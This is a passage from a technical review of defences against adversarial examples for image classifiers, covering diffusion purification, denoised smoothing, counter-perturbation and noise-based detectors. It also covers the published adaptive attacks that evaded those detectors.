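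The low-frequency attack in the last row adjusts a separate smoothing filter at each point of the image, blending neighbouring pixels into broad, gradual changes. It limits these changes with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. Broad changes survive noise that would easily hide sharp changes to individual pixels. On ImageNet, this attack left DiffPure with 0% accuracy on all three classifiers. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and also measured 0.0%, both for a newer version of DiffPure and for single-step denoising. It reports that its own purifier holds up much better, but that claim still needs independent testing.

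### Does purification remove the attack?

Much of DiffPure's early success depended on randomness. When Nie and colleagues used a version of the rebuilding process that adds no fresh noise, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Both versions remove the same amount of noise, so the size of this drop suggests that purification doesn't work mainly by erasing the attacker's pattern.

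*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by letting the attacker know the purifier's random draws. It concludes that these purifiers rely on randomness to avoid the attacker's best directions and have little ability to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and concludes that they rarely bring an attacked image back to the original, and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

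Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that an attack with accurate gradients steers the diffusion model itself, so that the purifier generates an image of the wrong class. Their proof describes what the attack optimises but not how often it succeeds, so the measured accuracies are the stronger evidence.

All of these tests target the purifier, so they don't show whether purification can correct a high-confidence image made without knowledge of it. Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Kassis and colleagues all limited how much the attacks could change an image, and none of their main results varies the margin. The attacks in *DiffBreak* even stop as soon as they succeed. Recovery from high-confidence attacks is therefore untested for diffusion purification. Testing it would take fairly little compute, because the attacker would need only the bare classifier's gradients. An experimenter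 could build Carlini-Wagner images with κ from 0 to 70, purify each one at several values of t*, and count how many get their original labels back.

### Smoothing with a denoiser in front

Randomized smoothing normally needs a classifier trained on noisy images, but a denoiser can remove that requirement. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) uses a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise in one step, then passes each cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. The vote and the certified radius work as before, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier.

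On ImageNet, this approach classified 71% of images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Part of the gain comes from a much better classifier, which the defender can use because it needs no special training.

Denoised smoothing is the only method in this group with a firm guarantee against some high-confidence attacks, because its certificate depends on distance and not on confidence. But the denoiser doesn't raise the largest radius that a given σ can certify. Covering the average κ = 70 attack on VGG16 would still require σ of at least 1.95, and the diffusion model would have to rebuild the object from an image that is mostly noise. Kassis and colleagues object that certification takes thousands of runs per image and that attacks can exceed the certified radius while remaining invisible. Both objections are fair, but the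 guarantee still holds within the radius.

### Noise followed by a filter

A filter removes noise with far less computation than a diffusion model. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, apply Gaussian noise (σ ≈ 0.18) and repeated bilateral filtering to a classifier's input, during both training and inference. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving the most weight to those that are close and similar in colour, so it smooths surfaces but keeps edges.

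The table shows accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training.

| Defence | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner | PGD with averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Filter, 10 times | 69.0% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 43.0% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter 10 times | 67.9% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then filter 50 times | 67.4% | 56.6% | 30.8% |

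The filter alone does almost nothing against these two attacks, but it adds to the effect of the noise. However, the attacks were mild. Stalder and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 50 steps with κ = 0, and averaged the PGD gradient over only two noise draws per step. They, too, did not test recovery from high-confidence attacks.

They then combined the noise and filter with adversarial training on larger networks. Their best network reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, just above the 73.71% of the leading network without such preprocessing, and took about 35% as much computation to train. But its accuracy fell to 73.00% under the version of AutoAttack that averages over noise. The leading network adds no noise, so its 73.71% needs no such correction. The method therefore reduced training computation without improving accuracy.

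Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack against their defence. The attack skips the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone, which they describe as using the true average of the preprocessor's output. But a bilateral filter isn't linear, so filtering the average image differs from averaging the filtered images. The defence still improved accuracy under this attack, which suggests some real benefit, although an attack using the exact average might have lowered accuracy further.

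In their explanation, the two parts combine well because they suit different attacked images. Noise should work when the wrong class reaches the attacked image in a thin strand, because a random step easily leaves it, and fail when the wrong class surrounds the image. An ideal filter leaves clean images alone and shrinks any deviation from them, so it should work best on attacked images far from the original. High-confidence images tend to be far away, but shrinking the deviation may not restore their labels. If a filter halved every deviation, the CIFAR-10 images that Sharma and Chen attacked at κ = 70 would be about 1.4 from their originals instead of 2.83, and the same attack reached a margin of 10 logits at a distance of only 0.27.

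### Computing a counter-perturbation

A change in the right direction could restore the label while being much smaller than random noise. Suppose an attacked CIFAR-10 image lies 2 units beyond a flat boundary. A change straight back to the boundary must be 2 units long, and one that is 60 degrees off course must be 4. Random noise would need a length of about 110, and half the time it would move the image further from the boundary. Subtracting the attacker's exact change would restore the label at any confidence, but the defender has neither the original image nor the correct label and must find a direction from the attacked image alone.

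Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, use the classifier's own prediction. Their defence adds a change γ that makes the predicted label ŷ more certain:

γ = the change that minimises L(f(x + γ), ŷ)

where f is the classifier and L its loss. The defended system then classifies x + γ. For a clean picture of a cat, this moves the image further into the cat region, and the attacker may have more trouble finding a way out.

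If the classifier already labels the attacked cat image as a dog, the anti-adversary pushes the image further towards "dog". Unless the step overshoots, every image that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one, whatever the margin. An attacker can therefore ignore the defence and attack the undefended classifier. Anti-adversaries may make adversarial images harder to find, but they aren't a way to recover the original label.

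Self-supervised reversal avoids this problem by using a goal that doesn't depend on the predicted label. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, train a small extra network on clean images to recognise when two altered views come from the same picture. Its loss needs no labels. An attack on the classifier also tends to disturb this second task, so attacked images have a higher loss. The defence searches for a small change r that lowers it:

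r = the change that minimises L_self(x′ + r), with ‖r‖ below a fixed limit

The defence then classifies x′ + r. This can restore the correct label if the change that repairs the self-supervised task also moves the image back to its original class. The link between the two tasks is empirical, though, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for an image that fools the classifier while keeping the self-supervised loss low. Mao and colleagues argue that pursuing both aims weakens the attack.

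The limit on r also makes deep attacks harder to correct. A correction long enough to cross a nearby boundary may be too short when κ is 40, even if it points in exactly the right direction. Raising the limit would allow longer corrections, but also larger changes to clean images.

The third method is for CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and labels an image with the caption whose embedding is closest. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, report that attacked images are "falsely stable": small random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. Their counterattack looks for a small change δ that moves the embedding as far as possible from where the attacker left it:

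δ = the change that maximises ‖E(x′ + δ) − E(x′)‖, with ‖δ‖ below a fixed limit

where E(x) is the embedding of x. If a little noise already moves the embedding a long way, the defence assumes that the image is clean and holds back.

False stability seems to contradict Dziedzic and Krishnan, who found attacked images unusually unstable. This may be because their attacks stopped just past the decision boundary, whereas an attack like PGD can end up deep in the wrong class, where noise rarely changes the label. But the two studies measure different things, and an embedding can move a long way without changing the label.

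If depth does cause false stability, the counterattack would detect high-confidence images most easily, but it might not correct their labels. Its objective rewards any movement away from the attacker's position, without favouring the original class. The image might leave the dog region and be labelled fox, or the limit on δ might keep it inside the dog region.

The main tests of all three methods limit how much the attacker can distort the input but don't control the margin. Recovery from high-confidence attacks is therefore untested for self-supervised reversal and the CLIP counterattack. The way anti-adversaries work gives no reason to expect such recovery.

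Defences of this kind have done poorly in independent tests, even without high-confidence images. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a range of methods that adjust the input or the network for each image, including anti-adversaries and self-supervised reversal. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary defended network without the adjustment, and some weakened the underlying network while taking longer to run. The study doesn't cover the CLIP counterattack, which appeared three years later.

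Lee and Kim found two more examples. One defence, SODEF, appeared to raise the accuracy of its underlying network under attack from 53.69% to 57.76%. When the attack used a direct gradient through the whole defence, accuracy fell to 49.28%, lower than without SODEF. Accuracy with the other defence, DISCO, fell from 47.18% to 0%. When a defence computes its correction from the input, an attacker can target the correction too, because changing the input also changes the correction.

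## Can noise expose an attack it cannot undo?

Noise can expose an attack even if the label stays wrong. It only has to change the classifier's output more than it would for a clean image, whereas correcting an attacked image requires returning it to one particular class. The defender can detect the change by comparing the logits or probabilities before and after adding noise.

In the invented curved-boundary example from earlier, with σ = 0.15 and a trace of −400, noise lowers the wrong class's margin by 4.5 logits on average, with a spread of 1.5 logits between draws. An image with a margin of 20 logits still has about 15.5 after noise, so almost none of its noisy copies get the correct label. But a defender who averages over 256 copies can measure the 4.5-logit drop to within about 0.1 logits. If noise leaves the margins of clean images roughly unchanged, the defender can use that drop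 to detect the attack.

If the wrong class's margin fell from 20 logits to 15.5, its softmax probability would barely change: among a thousand classes, it would still be at least 99.98%. Feature squeezing compares probabilities, and the other existing defences that Samavatian and colleagues tested as detectors compare only labels, so none of them would detect the fall.

### The odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that uses the logits. Let p be the class that the network predicts and i any other class. The test measures how far class i catches up with p under noise:

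gᵢ = average over ε of [Z(x + ε)ᵢ − Z(x + ε)ₚ] − [Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₚ]

Noise brings some pairs of classes closer together even on clean images, so the defender computes the mean and standard deviation of gᵢ for each pair on clean training images and expresses each new measurement as a number of standard deviations from that mean. The test flags the image if any class's score exceeds the threshold for its pair. The defender's guess at the original label is the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

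This lets the test identify the correct label even if the network misclassifies every noisy copy. Suppose noise cuts dog's lead over cat from 20 logits to 15 and barely changes its lead over the other classes. The network still classifies every copy as dog, but cat is probably the original class. When Roth and colleagues added noise to attacked images, the original class gained probability faster than any other class but never became the most probable.

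The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. They chose the label with a second classifier trained on the test's measurements for images attacked with PGD. In the last two rows, the attacker averaged over 100 noise draws at each step.

| Attack | Network | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| PGD | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
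| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 7-layer network | 4.8% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| PGD fitted to the noise | WideResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 56.0% |
| PGD fitted to the noise | 7-layer network | 2.8% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

In Roth and colleagues' experiments on five ImageNet networks, the test detected at least 99.6% of PGD images and flagged at most 1.9% of clean ones. Its detection rate also rose when PGD was allowed a larger distortion, whereas the detectors that compare labels or probabilities did worse as attacks got stronger. The experiments didn't vary a confidence parameter, so these figures don't show how often the test identifies the right label at a given margin.

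Roth and colleagues' attacked images were farther from the nearest boundary than clean images were, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness can't explain why noise moved their logits towards the original class. They also averaged the network's predictions over many random directions and found that the original class surrounded the attacked image on most sides. This is further evidence that the boundary curves around such images.

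### How an attacker passes the odds test

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that gᵢ is the predicted class's lead over class i before the noise, minus its average lead under noise. The test can therefore flag an attack either because noise easily destroys the lead or because the lead was abnormally large to start with. The numbers in this table are invented. The lead is over the original class for attacked images and over the runner-up for the clean one.

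| Image | Lead before noise | Average lead under noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| High-confidence attack | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| High-confidence attack fitted to the noise | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Attack that copies a clean image's logits | 10 | 9 | 1 |

With a threshold of 3, the test catches every attack except the last. The high-confidence attack shows the largest fall, although noise does not come close to undoing it. Averaging over the noise makes the lead more stable but does nothing to bring it down to an ordinary size, which explains why Roth and colleagues' informed attacker did so poorly.

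Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built an attack of the last kind. For each class t, they averaged the logits of clean images that the network puts in that class, giving a profile hₜ, and did the same for noisy copies, giving h′ₜ. Their logit mimicry attack then searches for a slightly altered image that minimises

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − hₜ‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + ε) − h′ₜ‖

They compared it with a Carlini-Wagner loss at κ = 50, with and without averaging over noise. All the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 steps. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the odds test detected while also flagging 5% of clean images. The noise strengths are for pixel values that run from −1 to 1.

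| Noise strength | κ = 50 | κ = 50, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5%, so the mimicry images looked more normal to the test than clean ones did.

The bottom row suggests that high confidence alone made the κ = 50 images detectable. Noise of strength 10 pushes more than 90% of the pixel values to their minimum or maximum, so the noisy logits can depend very little on the picture. The fall in the lead then depends almost entirely on how large the lead was before the noise, and this was enough to detect 98.6% of the images.

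At some noise strengths, the original class was also the most likely one on average for the κ = 50 images. Roth and colleagues never saw this with their PGD images, but the two experiments used different networks and losses. Hosseini and colleagues also don't report the margins their images reached under the pixel limit, so this isn't good evidence that noise can undo a margin of 50 logits. For the mimicry images, the original class wasn't the most likely at any noise strength, although their logits resembled those of ordinary clean images. An attack can therefore survive noise and go undetected without an unusually large margin.

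Tramèr and colleagues independently got the same result on Roth and colleagues' network, by making adversarial images whose logits matched those of a single clean image from another class. The test detected 17% of these images, and 0% when the attack also averaged the match over noise. Both versions of the attack fooled the classifier every time.

A detector trained on mimicry images still fails when the attacker adapts to it. Hosseini and colleagues trained a small network on clean and noisy logits, including those of mimicry images, and it detected 62.7% of mimicry images at a 5% false-positive rate. When the attacker also optimised against this detector, detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of mimicry images but only 2.9% of images from a fresh attack on its final version.

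### Requiring a nearby boundary as well

If an attacker avoids the noise test by going deeper into the wrong class, a defender could look for excessive depth. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined the two checks. Clean images withstand random noise, yet a well-chosen change of a tiny size is enough to relabel them. The detector accepts an image only if it has both properties:

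- Gaussian noise must not change the network's probabilities by more than a set amount.
- A gradient attack on the image must change its label within a set number of steps. The detector runs this attack itself, both towards a chosen class and towards any other class.

An image just past the boundary should fail the noise check, and one deep inside the wrong class should fail the boundary check. Yu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with an attacker who added a penalty for failing each check. The table gives detection rates for PGD when the detector flagged 20% of clean images. With a larger step size, the attack produced images that withstood noise better and lay deeper inside the wrong class.

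| Check | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| Boundary, towards a chosen class | 20.5% | 72.4% |
| All checks together | 49.4% | 61.2% |

At a 20% false-positive rate, the combined detector caught 49% of attacks in its worst result, while feature squeezing caught practically none of the attacks built to evade it. But 20% is a very high rate of false alarms, and when Yu and colleagues halved it, the combined detector's detection rate fell to 26%. The detector also took about five seconds per clean image, because each check against the boundary requires running an attack.

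Clean images meet both requirements, although Yu and colleagues concluded that the two conflict and that an attacker who meets one will tend to fail the other. In the flat-boundary example from earlier, noise with σ = 0.1 relabels an image 0.33 from the boundary only about once in 2,000 draws, while a change of 0.33 in the right direction relabels it every time. An adversarial image 0.33 past a flat boundary would have the same two properties. If the boundary curves around the image, the attacker has to move somewhat further past it, but some point there may still meet both requirements.

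Tramèr and colleagues looked for that point directly. They suspected that the original attack had failed because it tried to minimise four penalties at once. Theirs starts with a high-confidence adversarial image x′, made with 100 steps of PGD, and moves it back along the straight line to the original x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

At α = 1 the image passes the noise check but lies too far past the decision boundary, while an image near the boundary fails the noise check. A binary search looks for an image that passes both checks by trying the midpoint of the remaining range. It moves towards x if the image there is too far past the boundary, and towards x′ if the image fails the noise check. (The paper's written rule has these two directions swapped.) If the image fails both checks, the attack starts again from a new x′.

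This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet while staying within the distortion limit that Yu and colleagues had set, and the detector caught none of the images. The detector would have caught the starting image because of its high confidence, but the attacker used that image only to start the search.

Part of the weakness may have been in how the detector measured depth. Standard PGD takes fixed-size steps, but Yu and colleagues' code made each step proportional to the gradient. On a confident prediction, the softmax gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or less, so the attack may need many steps even if the boundary is close. The step count therefore depended on softmax confidence as well as distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with fixed-size steps.

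### DNNShield scales the noise to the confidence

Samavatian and colleagues' detector, DNNShield, compares probabilities, so it needs enough noise to bring a large margin most of the way down. Noise that strong would change the output for many clean images too. Their solution is to add strong noise only when the network is very confident, on the assumption that a confident clean image can tolerate it. The detector works as follows:

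1. Run the full network once and record the class probabilities.
2. Set the largest share of weights that the next run may ignore. The more confident the prediction, the larger this share.
3. For each filter (a small block of weights in a convolution layer), draw a random share up to that maximum, and ignore that share of its weights, starting with the smallest. Run the network again.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The result lies between 0 and 2.
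5. Accept the image if the difference is very small and flag it if it is very large. Otherwise, repeat the run with a new random draw, average the differences so far, and compare the average with two thresholds that are closer together.
6. Accept the image if the result is still unclear after four or eight noisy runs, depending on the setting.

The detector needs only one noisy run for more than 80% of clean images. It takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as the unprotected network on purpose-built hardware, but 15 to 25 times as long on an ordinary graphics processor.

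Ignoring the smallest weights first keeps the errors manageable. When Samavatian and colleagues dropped weights regardless of size, the detector flagged more than 90% of clean images. Scaling the noise also mattered. A fixed maximum of 20% of the weights was too little to detect attacks, while a fixed maximum of 80% flagged far too many clean images. Their test with fixed errors in the activations also flagged too many clean images, reaching 80% at its strongest setting.

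They justify the scaling with Cohen and colleagues' formula for the certified radius, which grows as the leading class gets further ahead. The formula only loosely supports giving confident clean images more noise, because it uses the share of noisy copies that get each label, not the softmax confidence. It also gives no reason to expect that noise will expose an attack, since a wrong label that is stable under noise also gets a large radius.

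The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Samavatian and colleagues ran 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked images, produced by ten attacks, through VGG16 eight times each. At similar confidence and noise levels, the probabilities changed more for the attacked images. When the noise was scaled to confidence, the two groups were clearly separate over the whole range of confidence the attacks reached.

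### Detection rates at high confidence

DNNShield detected an average of 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, and flagged 6% of clean images on each. Feature squeezing detected an average of 55% on VGG16 and 79% on ResNet50. The table gives DNNShield's detection rates for attacks aimed at the next class.

| Attack | VGG16, k = 10 | VGG16, k = 70 | ResNet50, k = 30 | ResNet50, k = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
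| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 91% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Elastic-net L1 | 91% | 78% | 98% | 88% |

The detection rate still falls as k rises, but much less than it did with fixed noise. On VGG16 at k = 70, feature squeezing caught almost none of the Carlini-Wagner images and only 4% of the elastic-net ones. This is strong evidence that noise can expose high-confidence attacks if the attacker ignores the detector.

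Some weaker attacks were harder to catch. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changes few pixels, but by large amounts. On VGG16, DNNShield detected only 67% of the images this attack produced at k = 5. Their mean confidence was 92.9%, so the detector would have added less noise to them than to the k = 70 images.

A 6% false-positive rate would also be a problem in practice. If one image in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise nearly 70 false alarms for each attack it caught.

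Samavatian and colleagues don't report how often the noisy runs returned the correct label, although the detector already makes those runs and counting would have been easy. This is the only experiment in which the noise rises with the attack's confidence, but without that count we can't tell from the detection rates whether scaled noise also improves correction.

### Attacks built against DNNShield

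To test an informed attacker, Samavatian and colleagues gave the attack an extra term that rewards probabilities similar to those of a clean image from the target class. A weight β sets the term's importance.

| β | Network | Images that fooled the network | Mean L2 distortion | Adversarial images detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | VGG16 | 100% | 2.48 | 99% |
| 0.001 | ResNet50 | 100% | 1.42 | 100% |
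| 0.01 | VGG16 | 100% | 10.14 | 95% |
| 0.01 | ResNet50 | 100% | 8.45 | 84% |
| 0.1 | VGG16 | 58% | 41.58 | 81% |
| 0.1 | ResNet50 | 31% | 46.99 | 39% |

The strongest version of the attack cut detection on ResNet50 to 39%, but it fooled the network on only 31% of images. Its distortion of 47 is clearly visible, since it amounts to an average change of about 31 of 255 steps per pixel value. The attack both fooled ResNet50 and escaped detection on about 19% of all the images it tried. With β = 0.01, it did so on 16%, with less than a fifth of the distortion.

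On VGG16, the tailored attack did no better than an ordinary one. The elastic-net attack at k = 70 was not designed to evade the detector, yet 22% of its adversarial images escaped detection, compared with 19% for the strongest tailored version, which needed about four times the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the defence should almost always do substantially better than one who doesn't. It suggests that the tailored attack was poorly designed, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

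One likely reason is that the added term compares only the probabilities from the full network, so it doesn't reward an image for behaving like a clean one when the detector drops weights. The attacks that beat the odds test matched logits and included the noise when matching them.

Samavatian and colleagues also tried expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step they injected noise that varied with the image's confidence, as DNNShield does, and the search didn't converge on a successful adversarial image. The search also failed with fixed noise, and they attribute that failure to the detector's changing response. They take both failures as evidence of robustness, but a search can also fail because the gradient is too noisy or the objective is badly chosen. They don't say how many noise draws they averaged at each step or whether more draws helped.

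The changing noise level shouldn't stop an attacker for long. An attacker can run the full network, calculate how many weights the detector would drop, and average the gradient over many draws at that level. Matching a clean image's logits would make this easier, because the confidence would settle near an ordinary value, which would also steady the noise level. The attacker could also start from one of the k = 140 images and move it back towards the original, checking at each point whether the detector accepts it, which requires no gradients through the detector. Neither attack is certain to succeed, but both adapt methods that reduced similar detectors to 0%.

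All the tests of DNNShield described here come from its designers, and a more recent comparison shows why outside tests matter. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector that doesn't rely on noise and looks for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one part of an image. One of its tests attacks an object-detection network while trying to evade the patch detector. As the attack got better at evading the detector, its effect on the network fell faster than the detection rate. The same attack lowered the detection rates of two rival detectors, Jedi and Themis, to well below those their own papers had reported against informed attackers, although nobody had optimised it against either.
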